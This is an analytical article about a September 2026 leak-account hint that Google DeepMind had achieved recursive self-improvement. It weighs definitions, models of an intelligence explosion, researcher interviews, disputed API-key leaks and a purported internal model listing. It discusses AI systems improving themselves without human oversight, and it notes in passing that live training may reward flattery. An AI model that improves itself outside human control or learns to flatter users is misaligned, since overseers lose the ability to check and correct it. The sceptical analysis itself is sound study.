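# Lyra's September 2026 Post Hinting That Google DeepMind Had Achieved Recursive Self-Improvement

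## What is recursive self-improvement, and what would count as achieving it?

On 11 September 2026 Lyra, an account on the social network X that publishes leaks about AI companies, congratulated Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in a short post with three oddly placed capital letters that spelled RSI. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same work better. By 13 September a rumor that Google had achieved it was spreading rapidly, according to *谷歌DeepMind，已经破解RSI?* ("Has Google DeepMind Already Cracked RSI?"), an article from the Chinese technology outlet Xin Zhiyuan (新智元).

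People took the letters "RSI" seriously because the leading AI companies are openly trying to automate their own research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that success could compress years of advances into months or less, and its co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. But people use "RSI" for things as different as a programmer working with a coding assistant and a machine that redesigns itself without human oversight, so whether the rumor was true depends a good deal on what it meant.

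Google would be improving Gemini, its family of general-purpose AI models, which includes a smaller, faster and cheaper line called Gemini Flash. Training such a model starts with a long run on text and other data. Later stages include reinforcement learning (RL), which trains the model by rewarding outputs that score well. Engineers save versions of the model, called checkpoints, during and after training. Programs send requests to a model and receive its answers through an interface called an API, and an API key is the secret code that grants access.

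### From a thought experiment to a company goal

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) points out that the argument relies on repetition. The first machine builds a second, the second builds a third, and each has to be better than its predecessor at building machines. The argument leaves open how long each round takes and how much harder each improvement is to find than the last.

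Ord credits the name recursive self-improvement (RSI) to Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing of 2001. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2026) traced the vocabulary from Good onward and found that most terms were used only by the people who coined them. RSI was among the few that caught on, but it reached a wide public only in June 2026. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, ties the surge to a report in which Anthropic said that its Claude models wrote 80 percent of its code, up from less than 5 percent before it previewed its coding tool. That report was about software engineers getting more done, rather than the machine superior to every human being that Good had imagined.

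People still define RSI differently. A research note from METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, observed that all uses of the term involve feedback from models' abilities to the improvement of models. Some people, including Elon Musk, call any such feedback RSI. Others reserve the term for a fully autonomous process, or for one that produces faster-than-exponential growth. The note's two authors had just written a paper on the economics of the subject with seven colleagues, and the group decided not to use RSI as a technical term. They ask instead whether feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in human labor, computing power or other outside inputs.

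A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, makes a different distinction, between "easy" and "hard" RSI. In easy RSI, AI systems replace human researchers and develop other, better AI systems. In hard RSI, a system rebuilds itself, for example by replacing part of its own architecture, while keeping its memories and goals. Most of the current argument and evidence concerns easy RSI.

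Google DeepMind's own researchers favor a broad sense of RSI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) considers four routes by which AI might develop from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly human-level, to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which outperforms large organizations of people. The routes are running human-level systems at ever larger scale, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of cooperating AI agents, and recursive improvement. The paper came out in June 2026, three months before Lyra's post, and a news account from that month, 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), already lists RSI as the fourth route. The paper's November 2026 revision defines RSI as AI facilitating its own research and development, so that the improved systems facilitate it further. It describes weak loops of this kind, with people still involved, as "arguably already at play".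 Its examples are automated searches for better network designs, AI help with designing chips, and AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model searches for better algorithms. By that standard, Google had RSI well before Lyra's September post.

### Four claims in three letters

The sentence "Google has achieved RSI" can make at least four claims:

1. Assistance: AI helps Google's researchers do their work.
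2. Whole tasks: AI carries out complete research or engineering tasks, which people set and review.
3. Closed loop: AI proposes, tests and adopts changes to a model or its training, without a person doing any of the steps.
4. Acceleration: the loop raises the rate of AI progress.

Assistance needs the least proof. Records of what a company's staff use, or a credible account of it, are enough. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, found that leading companies were already using their best models to help build better ones. An employee of one such company told the workshop that he was using AI to generate about a thousand practice environments for reinforcement learning, far more than he could have made himself. One generation of models was therefore helping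 to build the next, but this doesn't show that the work was going faster. The report also cites a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down in some cases.

Counting how many whole tasks AI completes is a useful way to judge its ability to do research. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. A single impressive result is weaker evidence because it leaves out the failures. For example, one automated pipeline came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Yet GPT-6, a much newer model, still fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's research that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

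Even if AI can do a large share of whole tasks, research may speed up less than that share suggests. Suppose that writing code takes half of a project's time, and AI makes that half ten times faster. The project now takes 55 percent as long as before, so it runs about 1.8 times as fast. If the coding took no time, the project would still run only twice as fast, because the other half would remain. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and it is one of the CSET workshop's models of how research automation could go, in which AI takes over some activities and the ones it cannot do limit the pace.

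Evidence of a closed loop would include a record of which change the AI proposed, how it tested the change, and who or what decided to keep it. It would also include a comparison of the checkpoints from before and after the change, using tests that the loop could not have trained on. The improvement is recursive only if the improved model then makes the next improvement.

The scope of the improvement also matters, as Google DeepMind's AlphaZero shows. The program became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go by repeatedly playing against itself and learning from the games, which improved as it did. Genewein and colleagues describe this as the data-driven form of recursive improvement, in which a system's outputs become training material while its design stays fixed. Google DeepMind therefore ran a self-improvement loop years ago, with no person playing or grading the games, but the loop made AlphaZero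 better at three board games rather than at designing AI. Games also provide a score, which general intelligence lacks. Genewein and colleagues call this the "Evaluation Problem" and consider it one of the most plausible practical barriers, because self-improvement may stall or degenerate without feedback that grows as fast as the models do.

Acceleration is the hardest to establish. It requires measurements over several cycles that show the rate of progress rising, and a way to separate the loop's contribution from everything else that was growing at the time. AI companies have kept adding computing power, and Chan and colleagues warn that historical data confound its effects with those of better software. An apparent software gain may therefore come from the added computing power.

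### Why a closed loop need not speed up

Progress does not necessarily accelerate once AI improves AI without human help. Suppose the first cycle of a closed loop takes 12 weeks, and each cycle makes the model 5 percent better on some agreed measure. If every later cycle also takes 12 weeks, the model keeps improving at the same rate, just as it would if a human team delivered the same gains on the same schedule.

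If each cycle instead takes 0.8 times as long as the one before, the cycles last 12 weeks, then 9.6, then 7.7, then 6.1, and so on. Five cycles take about 40 weeks and ten take less than 54, with the tenth lasting only 11 days. However many cycles there are, the total stays under 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 weeks. The first takes 12 weeks, so all the later ones fit into the remaining 48. Both loops are equally closed, but only the one with shrinking cycles accelerates.

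Whether a loop accelerates depends on the size of its gains as well as the length of its cycles. A loop whose cycles stayed at 12 weeks would still accelerate if its gains grew from 5 percent to 10 and then to 20. But if the gains shrink in step with the cycles, from 5 percent in 12 weeks to 4 percent in 9.6 and 3.2 percent in 7.7, the model improves by about 0.42 percent a week throughout. Shorter cycles at Google would therefore not by themselves show that progress was speeding up.

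Ord has shown that in a model with separate cycles, capability reaches infinity by a finite date only if both the cycle times add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit. If the cycles have a fixed length, growth can be faster than exponential but can't reach infinity by a finite date, however large the gains become. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case that meets both conditions in 1985. If computers double in speed every two years, and AI running on those computers takes over the work of improving them, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, so the doubling times add up to four years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. When a model predicts one, something the model leaves out must have taken over by that date.

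The cycles most likely stop getting shorter at some point. If no cycle in the example can take less than two weeks, they stop shrinking after nine cycles, at about week 52. Each cycle then takes two weeks, six times as fast as at the start, and if every cycle brings an equal gain, progress is steady again.

Several things could set such a floor. The most obvious is training time. Large training runs can take three months or more, as Chan and colleagues note, which is about the length of the first cycle in the example. A company can partly get around this by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training. Computing power is another limit, since it takes experiments to tell good ideas from bad ones. It is unknown whether those experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but if they do, the limited data available suggest that better software alone cannot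 produce an explosion.

Problems also tend to get harder. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They are not very worried by this, because a company that could run artificial researchers might multiply their number by 20 within hours or weeks, although those researchers would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

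Economists use one number, *r*, the returns to research effort, to describe how the gains from adding researchers compare with the growing difficulty of the problems. Once AI does all the research, progress slows if *r* is below 1, continues at the same rate if it is exactly 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. Chan and colleagues use estimates from three subfields of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. On average, these imply that under full automation each doubling of software quality would take about 76 percent as long as the last. If the doubling time started at today's roughly four and a half months, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

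That result is startling, but it is based on limited data. For two of the three subfields, the range of plausible values extends well below 1, where there is no acceleration. The estimates measure research labor by counting paper authors, and the calculation does not account for shortages of computing power and data. The 76 percent is also a doubling time, which depends on both the length of a cycle and the gain it brings, so it is not the same quantity as the 0.8 in the example. Chan and colleagues, who published in the same month as Lyra's post, concluded that the productivity gains from automation had not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems were probably getting close.

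### Where researchers disagree

The people who build these systems largely agree about the early stages. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including some from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Seventeen described much the same progression, in which tools first speed up researchers, then AI handles parts of a project while people keep the overall direction, and finally systems run complete research cycles on their own. These stages closely match assistance, whole tasks and a closed loop.

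After that, the predictions diverge. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. Company researchers said that academics had not been inside the companies to see one objection after another turn out false. Skeptics replied that companies answer to investors and have reason to exaggerate. Only two of the 25 people interviewed clearly rejected the premise that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement, but 16 of the interviews include technical doubts about explosive growth.

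Fifteen interviewees distinguished carrying out research from coming up with ideas worth pursuing, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two said the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones. One company researcher said that human time would stop limiting progress once a model could reliably judge its own answers. Another thought the change would be "much more gradual" than someone getting RSI to work one day, in which case no particular date would mark its achievement.

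These interviews are better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, some of whom they found through recommendations. The interviews also took place a year before Lyra's post, which is a long time in this field.

Participants in CSET's workshop disagreed along similar lines, and Toner and colleagues trace the dispute to four pictures of how automation unfolds. In the explosive picture, AI makes research 20 percent more productive at first, later ten times, then a hundred times, as each gain helps remove the next obstacle. The same process might instead fizzle if a given amount of computing power yields too little new science to keep it going. In Amdahl's picture, the tasks that AI cannot do limit overall progress. In the fourth, the "expanding pie", research may move very fast, but it keeps requiring new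 kinds of human contribution, so people remain central.

Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the matter in advance, because each side can interpret the same evidence to fit its own view. Models at the time of the workshop struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expect slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expect fast progress could blame flaws in the software tools that engineers would soon fix. The two sides could also disagree about what a growing share of automated tasks means, since the tasks that AI does first may simply be the easiest to specify and check. Toner and colleagues still want the data, especially on how much work companies hand to AI, how often people step in, and how fast training methods improve. Almost everything the public knows about this comes from what the companies choose to release.

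## What did Lyra post, and how did Google respond?

Lyra's whole post read "huge congRatulationS Indeed! @GoogleDeepMind". It appeared on X at 19:21 UTC on Friday 11 September 2026, just after noon at Google's headquarters in California.

Apart from those in Google DeepMind's account tag at the end, the only capital letters in the post are the R and S in "congratulations" and the I in "Indeed", which spell RSI. Even the first word, "huge", starts in lower case. This is unlikely to be an accident. "Congratulations" has an I too, but it comes before the S, so Lyra needed one from a later word to avoid spelling RIS.

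"Indeed" also sounds like agreement, as if Lyra were joining in someone else's congratulations, but neither of two detailed accounts mentions an earlier post of that kind. 新智元 presents the post as a message to Google DeepMind. The Ukrainian journalist Андрусяк (2026), in *Штучний інтелект Google міг створити розумнішу версію самого себе* ("Google's AI May Have Created a Smarter Version of Itself"), reports only that Lyra tagged the company. If Lyra had a Google announcement in mind, it was most likely the release of Gemini 3.8 Flash nine days earlier, on 2 September. Google's blog post about that release mentioned automated loops for evaluating and refining its models.

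Lyra did not name a system, describe a result, or give a date. A congratulation implies that something has succeeded, but "RSI" could mean anything from researchers getting help from AI to a closed loop that speeds up progress. This makes the post almost impossible to disprove. Lyra could say it referred to any tool Google later described that automates some of its research, and if Google described nothing, the work could still be secret.

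The capitals show that Lyra meant to hint at RSI, but not what Lyra knew. Two days before the post, according to 新智元, Business Insider had reported that Google co-founder Sergey Brin was deeply committed to RSI and wanted the company to pursue it as fast as possible. Anyone who had read that story and the blog post could have written the same four words.

According to 新智元, the post drew more than 1,000 likes, and half the commenters asked what Lyra knew while the other half tried to find out who Lyra was. The next day, Андрусяк called Lyra an authoritative insider and described rumors spreading among software developers. The commenters' questions were reasonable because the post gave them nothing to assess except its author's credibility.

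### The dispute over API keys

Lyra's next post was more specific and was aimed at Logan Kilpatrick, whom 新智元 identifies as the head of Google AI Studio, the service through which outside developers try Gemini models and obtain API keys. In Андрусяк's Ukrainian translation, Lyra told Google that it need not be so afraid as to revoke all of Google DeepMind's API keys, and that it should get in touch because its infrastructure had deeper problems. The Chinese version in 新智元 has "security vulnerabilities" instead of "problems", which makes the warning sound more technical and more alarming.

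Lyra then added that the keys had come from Google DeepMind employees and gave access to more than 1,000 internal checkpoints. Another account, Lentils, joked about the smell of fear and posted a screenshot that appeared to show an internal Google model with "rsi" in its name.

新智元 reports as fact that Google urgently revoked a batch of keys that night, but cites only Lyra. Андрусяк writes that Google had "allegedly" done so. The accounts also differ about which keys were involved. Lyra's post mentions all of Google DeepMind's keys, 新智元 a batch of them, and Андрусяк Lyra's own keys to internal test models. Canceling every key would have disrupted the work of the laboratory's own staff, almost none of whom might have noticed if only a few were canceled.

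If Google did revoke some keys, as Lyra claimed, that would make it more believable that Lyra had been inside Google's systems. It would be little evidence either way about whether one of the models there had improved itself, because any company that finds outsiders using its employees' keys has good reason to cancel them, whatever models they give access to.

The number of checkpoints is weak evidence of recursive self-improvement. A three-month training run that saved the model every two hours would produce 1,080 checkpoints, even if people made every decision. Neither account reports that Lyra compared the checkpoints on the same tests, and even a large improvement would not show who or what had chosen the changes.

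### The order of events

The timing of Lyra's two posts rules out 新智元's account of the order of events. In that account, Lyra posted the hint, Lentils produced the screenshot a few hours later, and only then did Lyra complain about the keys. This order makes events appear to progress from a clue to apparent proof to panic at Google.

The web address of every X post includes a number that encodes the time of posting. Dividing that number by 2²² (4,194,304) and dropping the remainder, which only distinguishes posts made at the same moment, gives the number of milliseconds since a starting point in November 2010. Adding 1,288,834,974,657 converts this to milliseconds since the beginning of 1970, the usual starting point for computer clocks. Андрусяк links to both of Lyra's posts, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

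| | Congratulation | Post about the keys |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the address | 2098492030787727804 | 2098511918793142685 |
| Divided by 2²² | 500,319,488,236 | 500,324,229,906 |
| Milliseconds since 1970 | 1,789,154,462,893 | 1,789,159,204,563 |
| Time in UTC | 11 September, 19:21:03 | 11 September, 20:40:05 |
| Time in California | 11 September, 12:21 | 11 September, 13:40 |
| Time in Beijing | 12 September, 03:21 | 12 September, 04:40 |

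Lyra posted the complaint about the keys 79 minutes after the congratulation, which leaves no room for a gap of several hours. Either Lentils posted the screenshot much sooner after the congratulation than 新智元 reports, or the screenshot came after the complaint. The post numbers establish only the order of Lyra's two posts. The number of Lentils's post would show where the screenshot falls in the sequence. Андрусяк's article, published almost 21 hours after the congratulation, covers both of Lyra's posts but not the screenshot. That fits a later date for the screenshot, but she may have chosen not to mention it.

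Google might have revoked keys because it had just seen one of its internal model names on X, but only if the screenshot came before Lyra's complaint. Otherwise, Google would have had to act on the congratulation alone, which exposed no key or model, or on something it had found earlier. Андрусяк attributes the alleged revocation to "these leaks" without listing them. The second post shows only that Lyra believed the keys were gone by 20:40 UTC. Google could have revoked them before the congratulation appeared, in which case the hint could not have prompted the revocation.

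### What Google said

Kilpatrick replied under Lyra's post about the keys that he had no idea which API keys Lyra was talking about, Андрусяк reported on 12 September. 新智元 still told its readers on 13 September that Google and DeepMind had not said a word. A shortened 新智元 reprint that evening said instead that there had been no further official statement.

Kilpatrick's reply is hard to reconcile with the broadest version of Lyra's complaint, that Google had canceled all of Google DeepMind's keys. Андрусяк describes him as a senior product manager there, and someone in that position would probably have heard about it. His reply is much weaker evidence against a smaller revocation, since a security team could have canceled a few keys without telling him, or he could have known and preferred not to discuss it publicly. As Андрусяк reports the reply, he also did not say that Lyra had never had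 access to internal models.

Kilpatrick answered only about the keys. No account from those days reports that anyone at Google confirmed or denied achieving RSI. Андрусяк pointed out that Google had not officially claimed it. A day later, cnBeta's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026) ("Google Rumored to Be Close to a 'Recursive Self-Improvement' Breakthrough as Calls to Slow the AI Industry Stir New Controversy") described the story as an industry rumor that Google had not confirmed. In this more cautious version of the rumor, Google was close to RSI but had not reached it.

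Google's silence on RSI is weak evidence either way. Google would have wanted to keep a breakthrough secret, and it had little reason to answer a four-word post if there was none. It had also just written publicly about loops that refine its models, so an unqualified denial would have been false under the broad definition of RSI that its own researchers use.

### Lyra's explanation

According to 新智元, Lyra later wrote that people should read Google's official blog and look at the time between the latest Flash releases, which Lyra said made it quite obvious that Google had RSI.

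Both of those were public. If Lyra relied on nothing else, the congratulation was an outsider's reading of published material, and the coded capitals made it look more like a leak than it was. Lyra may also have had private evidence and pointed to public evidence to protect a source. The claim about 1,000 checkpoints could be read that way. But the explanation, as 新智元 quotes it, mentions no checkpoint, internal document or conversation with an employee, so it gives others nothing new to check.

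The argument from release dates is also weaker than Lyra made it sound, because teams can work on several versions at once. By 新智元's count, Google had released three Flash versions in six weeks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash came less than three weeks after 3.7. 新智元 argues that human teams could not keep up this pace because each round of training and evaluation takes them at least three months. But if each version took 12 weeks to make and Google started a new one every three weeks, a new model would come out every three weeks after the first 12. Four versions would be in progress at any time, and each would start before the previous three were finished.

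With that much overlap, a finished model could not have helped with the early work on its immediate successor. It could still have helped with the later stages, or with a version started after its release. Release dates alone cannot distinguish this arrangement from a fast loop in which each model builds the next. That would require knowing when work on each version began and what the earlier models contributed to it. The blog post is the stronger part of Lyra's case because it is Google's own account of how it was improving its models.

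By late November Google's leaders were openly using the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI). *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) summarizes remarks to the Financial Times in which Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, attributed the laboratory's recent gains and faster releases partly to progress in RSI. Faridi uses the term in its broad sense, which is close to what Lyra had told people to look for in the blog. The remarks support Lyra's general reading of Google's direction much more than they support the idea that Lyra had detected a particular secret event on 11 September.

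## Who is Lyra, and how good is the account's record?

Lyra posts on X as @lyraxana, and almost nothing else about the account is public. Андрусяк gave the strongest endorsement, calling Lyra an authoritative insider, but cited no earlier leak that had proved right. Ukrainian technology journalists often use "insider" for anyone who passes on unreleased information, so the term doesn't necessarily mean that Lyra works at Google. 新智元 calls Lyra only a leak account. Neither says when the account became known or what it had posted before.

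Press coverage of the rumor contains no checkable claim that Lyra made before 11 September 2026, such as a model name, release date, feature or test version, though Lyra may well have made some. The post's thousand-odd likes suggest that the account already had followers, but that doesn't show that its earlier claims were accurate. Anyone on X can search for Lyra's older posts by date, but the results won't include posts that Lyra has deleted.

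The statements by Lyra that outlets report all date from 11 to 13 September. Only those about the API keys are specific enough to check, and no outlet reports independent confirmation of them. The coverage also contains no claim by Lyra about Gemini 4, the model that other leakers wrote about constantly in the second half of September. Lyra's record is therefore unknown.

The only clue to how Lyra obtains material is Lyra's own statement that the keys came from Google DeepMind employees. If an employee handed them over, that person might also know about the research. But keys also leak by accident, for example when a programmer puts code online without removing the key, so Lyra could have had access to the models without knowing anyone at Google.

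### Seeing a model and knowing how Google made it

A leaker with a working API key can request a list of the models the key gives access to and copy their names. This takes no judgment, so the names are right if the leaker copies them accurately. The leaker can also send a model questions and publish its answers, which give some idea of its ability.

Knowing what a research program has achieved is much harder. An API doesn't show whether Google had a closed loop. To find out, a leaker would need internal documents or a source on the project, and enough expertise to interpret the information.

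Even leaks about models often get details wrong, and several did in the weeks after Lyra's post. On 15 September, Fraga's (2026) *Gemini 4 Pro aparece em vazamento* ("Gemini 4 Pro Appears in Leak") reported that the model could write up to 256,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Google announced the model on 30 September under a different name, in Kavukcuoglu's (2026) *Gemini 4 Argon*. Its output limit was 1 million tokens, about four times the leaked figure, according to ケータイ Watch's *グーグル、新AI「Gemini 4 Argon」発表、出力100万トークンへ拡大* (2026) ("Google Announces New AI 'Gemini 4 Argon', Expands Output to 1 Million Tokens"). The software developer Simon Willison (2026) later listed the Gemini 4 models as Hydrogen, Argon, Carbon and Neon, with no Pro. The leak may have accurately described a plan that Google then changed.

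The name on a model can also be misleading. In mid-September a model labeled "gemini-3.8-flash" appeared in Arena, a website where people compare models in blind tests. Developers concluded that it was really Gemini 4 Pro, according to 新智元's *Gemini 4 Pro首测夯爆了！谷歌偷偷杀回第一* (2026) ("Gemini 4 Pro's First Tests Are Amazing! Google Quietly Takes Back First Place"). The model had programmed an elaborate mechanical butterfly in ten minutes, while Anthropic's Fable took about 30. Either the label was false or the developers had mistaken one of Google's smaller models for its flagship.

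Leaked outputs have similar limits. On 26 September an account called Lumina posted two drawings of a pelican riding a bicycle and attributed them to successive checkpoints of Gemini 4 Pro. One looked like a bright cartoon and the other like a mechanical sketch. 田 (2026) took the difference as a sign of post-training, the training that follows a model's main run, in *轮到谷歌踩油门了！Gemini 4泄漏、TPU上天、工程师因「太快」辞职* ("Google's Turn to Step on the Gas"). That was plausible, since Kavukcuoglu had confirmed the same week that Gemini 4 was in early post-training. But the drawings could not show whether people or an AI had decided how to train the model between the two checkpoints.

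Even if Lyra had access to Google's models, that access could not establish the RSI post's claim about what research had achieved. So if a list of correct model names from Lyra's past turned up, it would do little to support the RSI hint. It would be good evidence that Lyra had access and reported honestly, but someone can name models correctly without understanding how a laboratory does its research.

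### Leo's report on DeepMind

Another leaker, leo (@synthwavedd), published a report in June 2026 on discontent inside DeepMind. Like RSI, this could not be discovered through an API, but leo quoted employees, so readers could see what the claim was based on. Employees know whether they are unhappy at work, but they know less about how many of their colleagues feel the same, and those with a grievance are probably more willing to talk to a leaker. Readers also had to trust that leo had quoted the employees accurately.

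Later reporting fits the general picture in leo's report. In August, The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026) described fresh concerns that Google was absorbing DeepMind and ending its autonomy. By mid-September, according to 新智元, several prominent researchers had left, including Jeff Dean, who left after 27 years at Google to start a company. People leave for many reasons, and none of this proves that leo's quotations were accurate, but readers can compare leo's report with these events. That is much harder to do with Lyra's post, which quoted nobody and described no work.

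Anonymous sources can be more precise still. On 1 September, Pearl (2026), in *Right on Cue, Google Is Reportedly on the Verge of Shipping*, relayed a Wall Street Journal story, based on unnamed insiders, that Gemini 3.8 Flash could come out as early as 2 September. The story also gave the model's code name, "Skimaki". Google released the model on 2 September. "As early as" allowed for some delay, but the story named a particular product and would have looked wrong if Google had released nothing for a month.

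### How much should the hint change a reader's mind?

A hint from an account with no known record is still some evidence. Its strength depends on how much more likely the post would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

Take the claim that Google had built a closed loop, with numbers invented for illustration. Suppose a reader gave the claim a 10 percent chance before seeing Lyra's post. Suppose also that such a post had a 60 percent chance of appearing if the claim was true, and a 20 percent chance if it was false. In 1,000 situations like this, the claim would be true in 100, and 60 of those would produce a post. It would be false in 900, and 180 of those would produce one too. Of the 240 posts, 60 would be right, or 25 percent:

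P(true given the post) = (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 0.25

The reader should take the claim a good deal more seriously than before, but it is still three times as likely to be false as true. The result depends heavily on how often such posts appear when nothing has happened. These numbers are also invented, and each row starts from the same 10 percent:

| Chance of the post if the claim is true | Chance of the post if it is false | Chance of the claim after the post |
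|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 10% |
| 60% | 20% | 25% |
| 60% | 5% | 57% |
| 60% | 2% | 77% |

A long record of specific, correct claims about research would justify using one of the lower rows for Lyra. Without that record, there is little reason to think Lyra would not have posted if the claim were false, since public news alone could have prompted the post.

Readers can also easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose a reader had already raised their estimate from 10 to 20 percent after reading Google's blog. If Lyra's post was based only on that blog, the estimate should stay at 20 percent. Repeated hints can cause the same mistake. Independent hints from Lyra and four other accounts, each three times as likely if the claim was true as if it was false, would raise a 10 percent chance to 96 percent. If the other four accounts were only repeating Lyra, the chance would rise only to 25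 percent.

### How leakers come to look reliable

Followers tend to remember a leaker's correct predictions. When a company releases a model, people share the old post that named it, but nothing prompts them to share a post about a model that never appeared. Deleting wrong predictions distorts the record further. If a leaker makes 20 predictions, gets 10 right, and deletes eight of the 10 wrong ones, the account will show 10 correct predictions out of 12, a success rate of 83 percent instead of 50. No outlet reports that Lyra has done this, but the possibility is a reason to prefer a list that someone else kept at the time.

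Luck can also produce an impressive record. If 1,000 accounts each answered five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about 31 would get all five right. Those 31 would attract followers, while most of the others would go unnoticed. Some predictions are also easy to get right. Google was releasing Flash models every few weeks, so an account that kept predicting another one would have looked well informed without any inside knowledge.

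Real insiders sometimes get things wrong because companies change their plans. Google planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June, and its chief executive previewed it in May, but it had not come out by 26 September, 田 reported. Kavukcuoglu said the team had paused it to focus on the Flash models. A leaker who accurately reported the June plan would have been wrong about the release. A leaker with no visible wrong predictions may therefore be deleting them or making claims too vague to be proven wrong.

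Even a release date can be too imprecise to show whether a leaker was right. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, but it began reaching users of the Gemini app only on 13 October, according to Li (2026), in *Gemini app rolling out Gemini 4 Argon to AI Pro*. A leaker who predicted Gemini 4 for September and one who predicted it for October could both have claimed to be right.

Lyra's hint left far more room for interpretation than that. Lyra's followers could count it as a hit after Faridi reported Kavukcuoglu's remarks from November. If he had never mentioned recursive self-improvement, they would have had no reason to count it as a miss, so his remarks add little to Lyra's record.

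## What does the leaked model name show?

Unlike Lyra's hint, Lentils's screenshot contained a technical detail that people could examine. It appeared to show a model listing, the record that Google's API returns for a model. The model's name was "rsi-model-liverl-le", its display name was "RSI Model LiveRL LE", and its limits were 1,048,576 input tokens and 65,536 output tokens. In 新智元's translation of the post, Lentils asked readers to imagine that Google DeepMind really had such a model, along with ten more slots named "rsi-model-liverl-ns" and numbered 00 to 09.

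"Imagine if" is not a claim that the model exists. 新智元 gives details of only the first entry, so Lentils is the only source for the ten others and for the idea that they were for training. The article calls the screenshot hard proof, then concedes that no third party had verified it and that the name might be a prank or an internal test. It still concludes that, if the screenshot was real, the first model trained by a model was already running in Google's data centers. That doesn't follow, because a real screenshot would establish only that Google had an entry with this name, and anything more would depend on what the name meant.

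### What a listing contains

Google's *Models*, the public reference page for this part of the API, describes 13 fields that a listing can have. They cover the model's names and version, its token limits, the kinds of request it accepts, whether it supports "thinking", and the settings that control how varied its answers are. No field covers how Google trained the model, which earlier model helped, or how well it scores on any test.

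Such information could appear only in a model's short free-text description. Someone pasted a listing for Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Gemma 3 API not working*, a thread on Google's developer forum. The description in that listing gives the model's size class, token limit and release month, but nothing about its training. 新智元 reports no description for the RSI model. The display name is also free text, up to 128 characters long, so "RSI Model" is a label that somebody typed and the API returned.

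The token limits look like a fingerprint, but they are ordinary. They are powers of two, as limits in Google's listings often are:

| Model | Most tokens it can read | Most tokens it can write |
|---|---|---|
| rsi-model-liverl-le (screenshot) | 1,048,576 (2²⁰) | 65,536 (2¹⁶) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,048,576 (2²⁰) | 65,536 (2¹⁶) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 131,072 (2¹⁷) | 8,192 (2¹³) |

A new model based on Gemini would probably have these limits, as would a test entry that an engineer had copied from a Gemini template or a forgery by anyone who had seen a public listing. The limits would have been informative only if they had differed from Gemini's.

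The format is just as easy to reproduce, because listings are plain text that anyone can edit before taking a screenshot. Bifrost's *List models (Gemini format)* shows that other companies' software returns listings in the same format, so even an unedited screenshot might not come from Google. A mistake in the entry would not have exposed a fake either. In another forum thread, *List_models shows incomplete/invalid response for Gemma*, a developer pointed out that Google's own listing for a Gemma model lacked the required "name" field.

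Lyra's claim of access to more than 1,000 checkpoints fits the way Google's API lists models. The API returns at most 1,000 listings at a time, with a code for requesting the next page, so someone who had seen one full page and that code would know only that there were more than 1,000 models. This could be a coincidence, since 1,000 is also a number someone might make up. But if Lentils's names came from a list that long, the 11 containing "rsi" made up at most about 1 percent of it, and that many internal names probably include several that look exciting to an outsider.

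The best check would be for someone else with similar access to request the same entry. A failed request from an ordinary developer would mean little, because Google could have hidden or removed the model. Users in the Gemma thread got "not found" errors for models that had worked before. Answers from the model would also have been more informative than its listing, but 新智元 doesn't report that Lentils posted any.

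### What "LiveRL" might mean

Google has not publicly explained the name. According to 新智元, most people on X read "LiveRL" as live reinforcement learning, in which a model keeps improving while it is in use.

In ordinary RL, a model learns before its release. Suppose it attempts a programming problem eight times and two attempts pass the tests. Each pass scores 1 and each failure 0, so the average is 0.25. In one common form of RL, the training software subtracts that average from every score, which leaves +0.75 for each pass and −0.25 for each failure. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, to make attempts like the passes more likely and attempts like the failures less likely. After many rounds on many problems, engineers release the model with its weights frozen, so using it doesn't change it.

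Live RL would continue the adjustments after release, using the work the model does for real users. The score might depend on whether a programmer kept the model's code. The adjusted model would then return to users and produce the attempts for the next round. A careful company would still test each version before putting it into service, since users may reward flattery as readily as accuracy.

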